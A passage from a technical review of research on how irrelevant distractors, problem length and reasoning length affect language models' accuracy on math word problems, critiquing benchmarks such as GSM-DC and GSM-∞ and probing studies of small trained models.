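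The arithmetic and the style of wording are the same with 1 distractor as with 15, so they can lower all the scores but can't by themselves explain the decline in accuracy as distractors are added. The decline could still depend on them, since 15 awkward sentences are harder to read than 15 clear ones. GSM-DC also has no version that replaces the distractors with harmless filler of the same length, so it doesn't separate the effect of distractors from the effect of longer text.

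### An impossible power law

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate E roughly follows a power law in the number of distractors m:

E(m) = c × m^δ

Here c is the error rate with one distractor, and the exponent δ measures how fast errors increase as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, the paper reports an exponent of 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five, and concludes that problems with more steps make a model more vulnerable to distractors.

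The second exponent doesn't fit the published step accuracy. Grok-3-Beta's error rate at five steps was 57% with one distractor. With an exponent of 0.49, the error rate would exceed 100% at four distractors and reach 57 × 15^0.49, or about 215%, at fifteen. The measured rate at fifteen was 81%. An exponent of ln(81/57)/ln(15), or about 0.13, fits the two measured points and is close to the value reported for two steps.

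The exponent may describe final-answer errors instead. It would be 0.49 if those errors rose from 10% to 38%, which the range of the plot allows. But the paper refers to the plots of step accuracy and gives neither the data behind the fit nor a measure of how good the fit is. In any case, a power law with a positive exponent can't hold indefinitely, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

A simpler description is that losses compound, with each extra distractor independently spoiling a fixed share of the remaining correct solutions. That share would be about 6% for Grok-3-Beta and 17% for GPT-4.1, but two data points per model are too few to test this.

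Whether distractors do more harm in longer problems also depends on the measure, as it did in the comparison of Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1. The share of its accuracy that a model keeps when distractors are added is a sensible measure, because it should be the same at every length if mistakes about steps and mistakes about distractors are independent. The plotted declines look steeper for longer problems, but there are too few published numbers to test this properly.

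Even if distractors clearly did more harm on longer problems, that would not favour the pattern-matching account. A model has to choose the next quantity at every step, and each distractor gives it one more wrong option. Suppose 15 distractors raise its error rate per step from 5% to 10%. It would keep 90% of its accuracy without them on two-step problems but only 76% on five-step problems, although it makes the same kind of error in both. GSM-DC does establish that adding irrelevant quantities makes these models' written solutions worse, even when the quantities are indisputably irrelevant.

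### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model on 30,000 generated problems with up to 15 steps, then tested it on problems with up to 22. They compared five kinds of training data with different numbers of distractors. The table shows step accuracy.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, 2–15 steps | Test with distractors, 16–22 steps | Test without distractors, 2–15 steps | Test without distractors, 16–22 steps |
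|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Within the trained range, every kind of training with distractors greatly improved the model's accuracy on problems that contained them. Training on the hard set raised that accuracy from 35.9% to 78.0% without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training could therefore remove much of the small model's original weakness.

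On problems with more than 15 steps, the model did worse after training with light or medium distractors than after training with none. Only training with hard distractors gave better results than training without distractors in all four tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety.

This conclusion is less certain because the number of distractors each label stands for changes with problem length. A hard two-step problem has at least five distractors, but a hard 15-step problem may have only three. According to the appendix, light problems with 11 or more steps have none. Light training should therefore resemble clean training, especially on long problems, yet the model it produced was 15 points worse on clean problems within the trained range. Some other difference between the training sets, or chance during training, may be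 responsible.

Accuracy dropped sharply just past the trained length. After mixed training, the model solved 33.3% of problems with 16 steps and 6.3% of those with 22. If its error rate per step had stayed at its average for problems of up to 15 steps, it would have solved about 55% and 44%. The benefit of training with distractors also mostly disappeared. Mixed training was 11 points ahead of clean training at 16 steps, but the two were within 4 points from 17 steps on.

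This result agrees with GSM-Symbolic, where fine-tuning on problems with one added clause did not help with problems that had two. It contrasts with *R-HORIZON*, where reinforcement learning on chains of four problems helped with chains of eight. The model tested here had 1 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. The longer test problems also had longer solutions than any the model had trained on.

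### Searching for the next step

A guided search somewhat improved accuracy on problems longer than those in training. The model proposes several versions of the next step, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each partial solution. The search keeps extending the highest-scoring ones until the solution is complete. To create training data for the scoring model, a program found the first mistake in each sample solution and labelled everything before it as right and the rest as wrong.

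The search raised step accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 points on problems of up to 15 steps and by 2.6 to 6.3 points on longer ones. The largest gain took the model with medium training from 7.2% to 13.5%. The best result on the longer problems was 24.2%, after hard training, so the model still failed about three-quarters of them. The search requires the model to write several candidates for every step, and Yang and colleagues do not compare it with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation.

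### More operations in GSM-∞

GSM-DC problems have at most 22 steps, while GSM-∞ problems can have more than 100. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 models on problems without distractors and increased the number of operations until accuracy was near zero. The table gives the number of operations at which some of the models first fell below 50% and 10% on the hardest type of problem. The last column shows after how many operations a model would fall to 10% if its error rate per operation were constant.

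| Model | Below 50% | Below 10% | 10% at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | Over 130 | 332 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 110 | 233 |
| o1-mini | 50 | 90 | 166 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 30 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 17 | 20 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, handled problems with about four times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 could before its accuracy fell to 50%. It averaged 94% on problems with up to 30 operations, which is far more operations than any GSM8K problem needs.

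Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, staying near 100% at first, then dropping steeply and leveling off near zero. If errors compounded at a constant rate, accuracy would lose the most points at the start, and a model would reach 10% at 3.3 times the length where it reached 50%. Of the 17 models with both figures, 16 reached 10% sooner than that, as would happen if the error rate grew.

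Accuracy may fall as operations are added partly because the problems also contain more sentences. Output limits may contribute too. Many of the models could write only about 4,000 tokens per response, and Zhou and colleagues redesigned their easiest set of problems because long solutions hit that limit and caused a sudden drop in accuracy.

The direction of the calculation also affects accuracy. In a forward problem, the model might add the numbers of lions and monkeys in a zoo to get the total number of animals. In a reverse problem, it gets the total and must find the number of monkeys. With the same number of operations, 17 of the 18 models did worse on reverse problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest type, though, five models, including DeepSeek-R1, did better on reverse problems. The number of required steps therefore doesn't fully determine how hard a problem is.

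### Added noise and repeated attempts

Zhou and colleagues then added distractors until the problems were about 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens long. They scored each model by adding up its accuracy on problems with increasing numbers of operations, starting at 2 and stopping when accuracy fell below 5%.

| Model | No noise | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
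| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 618 | 184 | 150 | 109 |

All ten models in this test lost more than half of their score at 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest score without noise but ranked seventh at 32,000 tokens, so a model's ability to carry out many operations is a poor predictor of how well it handles irrelevant ones.

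The noise makes the text much longer, so the test doesn't separate the effect of length from that of irrelevance. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a retrieval program that picks out passages that seem relevant before the model answers. This helped when the noise consisted of statements like "The sky is blue" or invented commentary about the problem, but it failed with the distractors from the graph, which resemble the needed sentences too closely.

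Zhou and colleagues left dedicated reasoning models out of the tests with noise because the models were too slow or expensive to run. DeepSeek-R1's 100-operation result therefore comes from problems in which every quantity matters.

Zhou and colleagues sampled many answers to each noise-free problem from two small models and used the best one. Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by about the same amount, so steady gains required exponentially more computation.

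The compounding baseline predicts this result, though they found it surprising. If each step is correct with probability p, doubling the number of attempts makes up for halving each attempt's chance of success. Each doubling therefore allows the same number of extra steps, ln(2)/(−ln p), which is between 6 and 7 when p = 0.9. Someone who doesn't know the right answer also needs a way to recognise the best attempt.

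### Newer models

Yang and colleagues write that testing reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 on GSM-DC would strengthen their findings, and they plan to do so. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the forum replication of the NoOp test, used models from 2026, but its problems come from templates and don't let researchers vary steps and distractors separately.

*Long-Context Mathematical Reasoning on GSM-Infinite* (2026), a results page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists GSM-∞ scores from March 2026 of 87.1% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 47.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.2% for Qwen3-32B. Gemini's score suggests that at least one newer model does well on some version of the test. But the page gives a single accuracy for each model, without the number of operations or the amount of noise, so readers can't compare these scores with those from 2025 or tell whether steps or distractors caused the remaining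 errors.

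## Letting the model reason for longer on the same problem

GSM-DC and GSM-∞ set the number of steps and distractors in each problem but not how much the model writes, so they don't test the effect of reasoning length. If extended reasoning helps a model understand a problem, the model should solve the same problem at least as often when it reasons for longer. Researchers have tested this in three ways, and the results depend a good deal on the method.

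### Three ways to compare short and long reasoning

The easiest way to study how reasoning length affects accuracy is to collect responses to many problems, sort them by length and compare their accuracy. This mixes the effect of length with that of difficulty, because harder problems tend to lead to both longer responses and more wrong answers.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because models don't always write more when a problem requires more. Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* that models tended to reason for longer on simple problems and less on complex ones, as cited by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

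Comparing several responses to the same problem keeps the difficulty constant, but the responses still differ in other ways. If a model makes an early mistake and then adds steps to correct it, the response becomes longer and is also more likely to be wrong. In that case, the extra length results from the mistake and doesn't cause the wrong answer.

To rule that out, a researcher has to set the length of the reasoning, by telling the model how much to reason or by giving it a token budget. The researcher then tests every problem with every instruction, however hard the problem is for the model. But how the instruction works remains unclear. Models follow it only roughly, and a request for thousands of tokens may suggest that the question is harder than it looks.

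The choice of which attempts to repeat also affects the measured gain. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) describes a design for programming tasks that allows more steps on tasks a model failed and fewer on tasks it solved. Because responses vary at random, a model would solve some of the failed tasks on a second attempt even with the same number of steps. A gain on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that extra steps help unless the researcher also reruns them with the original number of steps.

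### Sorting responses to different problems

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 150 competition problems from MATH-500. Each model answered every problem three times, and the researchers sorted each model's 450 responses by length into ten groups of 45.

| Model | Shortest group | Best group | Ninth group | Longest group | Average words in longest group |
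|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 49 points from its best group of responses to its longest, and R1-Qwen-7B's fell by 67. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy also fell, by almost 16 points in its longest group and 31 in the ninth. These drops come from Zhai and colleagues' own figures, but they write that length made essentially no difference for Qwen3 and that its longest responses were only a few points below its best. Most of these percentages have a margin of error of more than 10 points, so the recovery from the ninth group to the longest could be chance, but Qwen3's accuracy was not flat across the groups.

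The difference between the models is still evidence against a general law that every extra word adds a fixed risk of error. On the same problems, Qwen3's longest responses were about twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's and were right almost twice as often. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long response from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that it is having difficulty with the problem, while Qwen3 routinely writes long responses.

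An output limit might also explain part of the difference. The paper reports a cap of 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3's longest group averaged 8,898 words, so the cap can't have applied to every model as described. If it applied to DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Qwen-7B, it would have cut off some of their longest responses before the answer. R1-Qwen-7B solved 93.6% of MATH500 problems in *R-HORIZON*, where most models could write up to 64,000 tokens, but only about 71% of the selection used here.

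Models write longer responses to harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions averaged about 300 words in prealgebra and 1,190 in intermediate algebra. But the problems' official difficulty levels, from 1 to 5, explain little of the drop in accuracy as responses get longer. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the DeepSeek-R1 responses no longer than the median for their level, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%, which implies about 72% for the longer half. Splitting the responses by length alone gives nearly the same gap, 88% against 71%. Five levels are a coarse measure, though, and two problems at the same level can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model.

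A similar curve appears outside mathematics. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters checked factual claims most accurately when its reasoning was of medium length. According to the paper, length is not the cause, because harder claims need longer reasoning.

### How much of the reasoning a model needs

Zhai and colleagues also cut correct responses short. They gave a model the first step of its own reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and made it answer immediately each time. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1 still answered correctly without the last 69% of its steps on average, and QwQ-32B and Qwen3 did so without the last 91%.

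When given a problem about the domain of log x², DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although the first was enough for the right answer. It then considered whether the logarithm was natural or base 10, tried another reading of the expression, and eventually returned to where it had started. The extra reasoning neither helped nor harmed the result in this case.

The percentages probably overestimate how much of the text is useless. The measurement begins with the first step, so it doesn't separate what that step contributed from what the model could have worked out from the problem alone. Given the same partial reasoning from Qwen3, GPT-4o mini needed all but the last 31%.

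It is also hard to know in advance when a model should stop. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two steps in a row had the same final number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation.

They attribute the excess to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. In their mathematical model, each attempt at progress has a fixed probability of success, and a failed attempt carries no penalty. Stopping therefore always gives up some chance of success, so no finite average length is optimal. Subtracting a small penalty for every step would make a finite length optimal. This theory explains why responses get long, but it can't explain why long ones are wrong, because it assumes that extra reasoning never spoils a solution. The theory of Wu and colleagues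 allows for long responses being wrong, because it assumes that every step carries some risk of error.

### Several answers to one problem

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared responses of different lengths to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that were easy for a model or that it almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest for responses at or just below the average length of the correct ones, and lower for those that were much shorter or longer.

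Part of that peak may come from how the paper measures length, using the average and spread of the correct responses to each question. If a question has only a few correct responses, their lengths can't be far from their own average, while wrong responses can be any length. Accuracy would then seem to peak at middle lengths even if length had no effect.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tried to remove another difference between attempts, the plan each one follows. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short responses with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. Before this matching, the correlation between length and correctness for a small Qwen3 reasoning model was about −0.25, meaning that longer responses tended to be wrong more often. With the plan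 held constant, the correlation almost disappeared.

Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was only 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500. For DeepSeek's small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it was 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer responses did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, such as putting the answer back into the problem. Text that only restated or elaborated on earlier steps made no difference.

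Holding the plan constant also excludes many of the cases that matter most. Suppose a model calculates that the baker has 18 rolls left, writes that this may be wrong, and switches to a different reading of the question. Its plan has changed, so Wang and Reid would not pair that response with a short one that stopped at 18. Their comparison suggests that wordiness is harmless, but it provides little evidence about the effect of reconsidering an answer.

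In another experiment, the researchers wrote short and wordy versions of responses with the same facts and operations, hid the numbers, and had models complete the answer. The wordy version typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many of the differences could be chance. When every number was hidden, filler of the same length without reasoning gave none of this benefit, so extra tokens alone don't seem to help.

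*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) used length to choose between answers. Picking the shortest response raised accuracy for most models, and picking the one with the smallest share of failed steps raised it further. The paper calls this causal evidence, but the method only selected among responses and didn't change their length. Short responses would also be right more often if models wrote more when their reasoning was going wrong.

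### Counting an apple and an orange

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models perform worse. They tested nine 2025 reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen in two main ways. In the first, they put a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt, from zero to about 16,000, and told the model to use all of it. (They ran OpenAI's models at low, medium or high effort instead.) In the second, they mentioned no budget and ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest.

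In the simplest task, the model has to count two things. A question starts with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five irrelevant statements, for instance about probabilities, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. A second version uses snippets of Python code as distractors.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason at length. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, whether the researchers set a reasoning budget or let the model choose the length. With Python snippets and a set budget, accuracy fell to about 80%. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on the version with numbers. When it chose its own reasoning length on problems with five distractors, its shortest responses were right 70% of the time and its longest 30%. There was no clear trend when the researchers set the budget.

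The contrast suggests that DeepSeek-R1's long responses were mostly a result of distractors misleading the model, which also caused its wrong answers. The decline in Claude's accuracy is better evidence that extra reasoning caused errors, because it also occurred when the instruction determined the length.

Ordering a model to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question might itself cause errors. Gema and colleagues therefore tried a milder prompt, with a token budget and a note that the model didn't need to use all of it. The Claude models still became less accurate on the version with numbers as the budget grew. More distractors also worsened the decline. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost accuracy with a single distractor, while Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 lost accuracy only with several.

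In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors. They tried to use everything in the prompt, a habit like the one Shi and colleagues suspected in models trained on ordinary school problems. OpenAI's models were mostly unaffected by the distractors and stayed above 92% at every length on the version with numbers, though o3 also wrote less than Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

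This is the most direct evidence that longer reasoning can make a distractor more harmful, but the researchers designed the task to produce the effect. They found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on GSM8K, or on GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to real school problems. So longer reasoning doesn't make a model more distractible every time a problem contains an irrelevant number.

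### A paradox that isn't there

OpenAI's models had a different weakness, which Gema and colleagues tested with trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. In one, a room holds n people, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to give the number of rooms, which is 1.

Models often began by noting that the question resembled the birthday paradox, then applied the mathematics of the real paradox. When models had set reasoning budgets, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues' explanation is that the distractors made the famous puzzle harder to recognise, so the model focused on the actual question.

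This fits the pattern-matching account well. An irrelevant sentence shouldn't help a solver who has understood the question, but it would help one who had mistaken it for a different problem. But the question is worded as a trick, and a cooperative reader might also assume that nobody would mention shared birthdays just to ask about the number of rooms.

### When the method changes the result

In another task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as sleep, stress and hours of study. Hours of study predict the real grades best. When given no example students, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study and more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and its predictions got worse. Other models showed mixed trends, and Qwen3-32B improved with more reasoning.

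Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely removed the decline. This makes the task weaker evidence about understanding, because a model without examples has no information about how strongly sleep is related to grades among these students. It has to guess, and Claude's guesses became more elaborate with longer reasoning.

The logic puzzles are more revealing. Each one gives clues about several people and their attributes, and the model has to work out, for example, which position the designer is in. The puzzles range from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 grids, and all but the largest include distracting clues. The table shows how accuracy changed as the model reasoned for longer on these puzzles and on the counting questions with irrelevant numbers.

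| Models | Counting, length set | Counting, own length | Puzzles, length set | Puzzles, own length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Worse | Worse | Better overall | Worse |
| o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 | Nearly perfect throughout | Unchanged or slightly worse | Better or no clear trend | Worse |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Better, then level | Worse | No clear trend | Worse |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Much worse | Unclear | Worse |

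When the models determined their own length, all nine got worse at the puzzles in their longer responses. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, the Claude models and o3-mini generally improved. (For DeepSeek-R1 with a set budget, the main text of the paper reports a pronounced decline and its appendix no clear trend.)

Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they decide how much to reason. They point out that in the longest responses, models tested many unnecessary hypotheses and doubted correct deductions. But a model that has made a wrong deduction will also run into contradictions, test more hypotheses and write more. If long reasoning itself caused the errors, asking for more of it should also have done harm, but it helped several models.

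The same caution applies to a follow-up in *Lost in the Noise*, which also ranked five answers to each question by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With documents chosen to mislead, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. This could be because extra reasoning made distractors more harmful, or because models wrote more whenever a document misled them. Distractors did lengthen the responses, as they did for Qwen3 8B in †DAGGER.

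### Questions with no determinate answer

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) used instructions to vary how long models reasoned, and registered the analysis before collecting the data. Seven models each answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, which gave 7,875 responses. The instructions were to answer directly, to reason in about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or to reason step by step with no set number. Every model answered every question under every instruction, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results.

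For 31 of the questions, such as forecasts with nothing to base them on, the correct choice was that the answer cannot be determined. The models chose it 77.1% of the time when they answered directly. This fell to 66.5% with up to 3 reasoning steps, 64.7% with about 7, 64.4% with about 15 and 62.1% with no set number. On 14 control questions with definite answers (easy multiplications and probabilities), accuracy stayed within 2 points of 83.7% on average.

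Most of the loss came from going from no reasoning to a little. Increasing the reasoning from 3 steps to 15 added only about 2 points to the loss. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether to reason at all, and gives much weaker evidence about reasoning for longer.

The result also depends on what counts as correct. Asking for fifteen steps of analysis may push a model towards a best guess even if it still recognises the uncertainty. The controls were calculations, so the test has no questions where "cannot be determined" would be a plausible but wrong answer. Without such questions, we can't tell whether models became worse at recognising unanswerable questions or still recognised them but chose that option less often. The finding resembles o3's tendency to solve some nonsensical word problems as if they were normal.

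Three Qwen2.5 models showed a clear extra loss on the unanswerable questions, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a smaller one that could be due to chance. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, showed the opposite pattern, and Bogdan concludes that reasoning helped it. But its accuracy on the controls fell by more than 20 points when it reasoned, which could produce the same result without any improvement on the unanswerable questions. Accuracy on the controls was stable on average but changed a lot in individual models.

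One planned check allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question. The estimated effect was still negative, but the probability that the true effect was negative fell from practically 100% to 93.5%, just below the 95% Bogdan had required for the main analysis. With only 45 questions, a few unusual ones can strongly affect the result.

When Bogdan repeated the analysis using the number of steps the models wrote, the effect reversed, and more steps seemed to help on the unanswerable questions. Counting paragraphs instead of sentences made the effect negative again. The logic puzzles of Gema and colleagues showed the opposite discrepancy, with longer natural reasoning linked to errors and longer requested reasoning often linked to better results. The methods disagreed about the direction of the effect in both experiments, which is good reason not to treat the length a model happens to write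 as a substitute for a length that researchers set.

Bogdan acknowledges that none of the seven models was a specialised reasoning model. Models trained to write long chains of thought may have learned to recognise unanswerable questions, or may be even more inclined to answer them.

### Hard problems and easy ones

These losses are small compared with the gains from extended reasoning. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one response.

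High scores on long or hard problems help narrow down why a model fails easy ones. Under the compounding baseline, a model that solves 90% of problems with 30 required steps gets each step right more than 99.6% of the time. If such a model fails a two-step school problem, poor arithmetic is probably not the reason.

A model's results on long problems are a poor guide to how it handles irrelevant information. DeepSeek-R1 did very well on long GSM-∞ problems in which every quantity mattered, yet most of its longest responses to counting questions with five distractors were wrong. Gema and colleagues used a compressed version of the model for the counting questions, but these only require counting to two.

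In a competition problem, nearly every quantity matters and the first idea often fails, so a model does better if it uses all the information and distrusts a quick answer. These habits hurt accuracy when the quick answer is right and the rest of the text is irrelevant. A benchmark of only hard problems can't show this, however high the model scores, because it has no questions that the model would get right by stopping early.

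The counting results come from 2025 models and don't show whether later models have the same weakness. A simple test would be to run a current model on the counting questions at each of its effort settings, with and without the distractors, and see whether accuracy falls with more effort only when the distractors are there.

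## Evidence from inside models and from training

A score doesn't show why a model got a problem wrong. In the baker problem, a model could answer 13 because it habitually subtracts or because it misjudged whether the small rolls matter, and its chain of thought may not show which.

Probing gives more direct evidence. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier to read a particular fact from them, such as whether the answer depends on a given quantity. In controlled training, researchers choose everything a model learns from, so they know which problems are new to it and can change one feature of the training to see its effect.

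### A model that saw only generated problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used both methods. They trained a small model of about 100 million parameters from scratch, using the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The training problems came from their own generator, iGSM, which is also the source of GSM-DC's vocabulary. The training data included no text from the internet, so the model can't have learned the test problems from there.

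Like GSM-DC problems, iGSM problems describe in random order how quantities depend on one another, and include some quantities that the answer doesn't need. The solutions in the training data calculate only the necessary quantities, in a workable order, using arithmetic modulo 23. Even ignoring names and numbers, there are at least 7 billion solution patterns with 15 operations, far too many for the model to memorise. Ye and colleagues also excluded the test problems' solution patterns from the training data.

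They trained one model on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21, then tested both on longer ones. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy if the error rate per operation stayed the same as at the longest trained length.

| Longest problems in training | Operations in test | Accuracy | At a constant error rate |
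|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 99.3% | – |
| 15 | 20 | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| 15 | 23 | 77.9% | 98.9% |
| 21 | 21 | 99.5% | – |
| 21 | 28 | 96.0% | 99.3% |
| 21 | 32 | 84.3% | 99.2% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model learned a reasoning skill rather than memorising templates, and its high accuracy on new and longer problems supports this. But the model fails far more often on the longer problems than compounding per-step errors would predict, so whatever it learned is less reliable outside the trained range.

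The Llama model in GSM-DC's training test was about ten times as large as the model trained on iGSM, but it did far worse on problems longer than those in its training data. This may be because it trained on only 30,000 problems, while iGSM can generate an unlimited number.

### What the model had worked out before it wrote

The model almost never calculated unnecessary quantities, even on problems longer than those in training. To avoid these, it has to identify the necessary quantities at some point. People usually do this on paper by working backwards from the question, but the model's solutions contain no such planning.

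Ye and colleagues therefore probed the model after it had read the problem and the question, but before it wrote anything. They added the name of one quantity to the text and trained a linear classifier to determine from the model's activations whether the answer depended on that quantity. They kept the model's weights fixed apart from a small adjustment to the input layer. The classifier was right 99.8% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% of the time on problems with 23. The same probe did much worse on a network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what the model had learned.

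Before the model was given a question, another probe could detect which quantities depended on which others. The training solutions never required the model to work out these dependencies for quantities the answer didn't use.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, however, so the model's mistakes are better evidence that it uses what the probe finds. Ye and colleagues replaced the question in generated problems, which made the model include more unnecessary quantities in its correct solutions. On 15-operation problems of this kind, the probe was right about 93.4% of all quantities but only 31.6% of the unnecessary ones that the model calculated. In the other two-thirds of those cases, the activations had already marked the quantity as necessary before the model wrote the first line of the solution.

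Ye and colleagues also examined wrong solutions, looking at the first quantity the model calculated too early. On problems with 23 operations, a probe had classified that quantity as both necessary and ready to calculate in 58% of cases. They conclude that many mistakes are systematic and don't come from randomness in choosing the next word. The probe doesn't explain the other 42%.

When it makes these errors, the model seems to be following a procedure that sometimes selects the wrong quantity, and it would probably repeat the mistake if it tried again. The errors therefore don't fully fit either of the two accounts of wrong answers. A repeated wrong answer can come from a fallible procedure, even though it looks like a sign of a learned habit.

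A model's number of layers limited how far ahead it could plan. Ye and colleagues found that early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question, while later layers also identified those several steps away. On 32-operation problems, a 20-layer model scored 87.4%, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters scored 27.3%. They note that a model wouldn't need so many layers if its training solutions included the planning backward from the question. A reasoning model that writes out its plan may likewise need fewer layers.

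The study shows that a small language model can learn to separate necessary from unnecessary quantities before it starts writing. It doesn't show that commercial models do this. Commercial models learn from a vast mixture of texts, while the study's model learned from one kind of problem with perfect solutions attached. iGSM also leaves out most of the everyday knowledge that real word problems require. Ye and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to models like GPT-4, whose activations they couldn't examine. GPT-4 failed to learn iGSM from a few worked examples, even on 11-operation problems with easier arithmetic. It made some similar mistakes, such as calculating unnecessary quantities, but possibly for different reasons.

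### Distractors and uncertainty in reasoning models

*Lost in the Noise* tested reasoning models that had learned from ordinary text. It added three kinds of distractor to questions from 11 benchmarks: random documents, random chat histories, and documents that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. For competition maths problems, the model-written documents discussed concepts from the problem. The table shows the scores of five models on AIME 2025, the only purely mathematical benchmark of the 11.

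| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Related documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 82.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

The paper's summary reports a drop of up to 80%, much larger than any in this table. That figure is the relative fall in R1-Llama-8B's harmonic mean across all 11 benchmarks, from 32.4 to 6.3. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest scores, and this model's score on one test of tool use fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The model lost 35% of its accuracy on AIME.

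Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4 to 6 points on AIME, equivalent to one or two of its 30 problems. DeepSeek-R1 lost 35 points with the related documents but only 6 or 7 with random text. This large difference suggests that the documents' topic mattered, at least for this model.

In the same paper, accuracy also fell and reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. The models apparently used the extra tokens to work out whether the similar material was relevant.

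The researchers measured entropy to test whether distractors make models less certain. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of the probability on one. It rose steadily as they increased the number of related distractors from zero to ten. But their measure uses only the ten tokens with the highest entropy in each answer, and a longer answer has more chances to include highly uncertain tokens. Entropy could therefore rise partly because distractors make the answers longer.

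They also measured Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the distractors in the counting questions from Gema and colleagues. This attention was much higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, and they take this as a sign that the model relied on the distractors.

This evidence is only correlational. Once a model has selected an irrelevant number for a calculation, it will attend to that number while calculating, so the mistake may cause the attention. Especially confusing distractors could also increase both attention and errors. A model may also attend to a number in order to exclude it, so attention does not show that the number was used.

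### Switching off parts of a model

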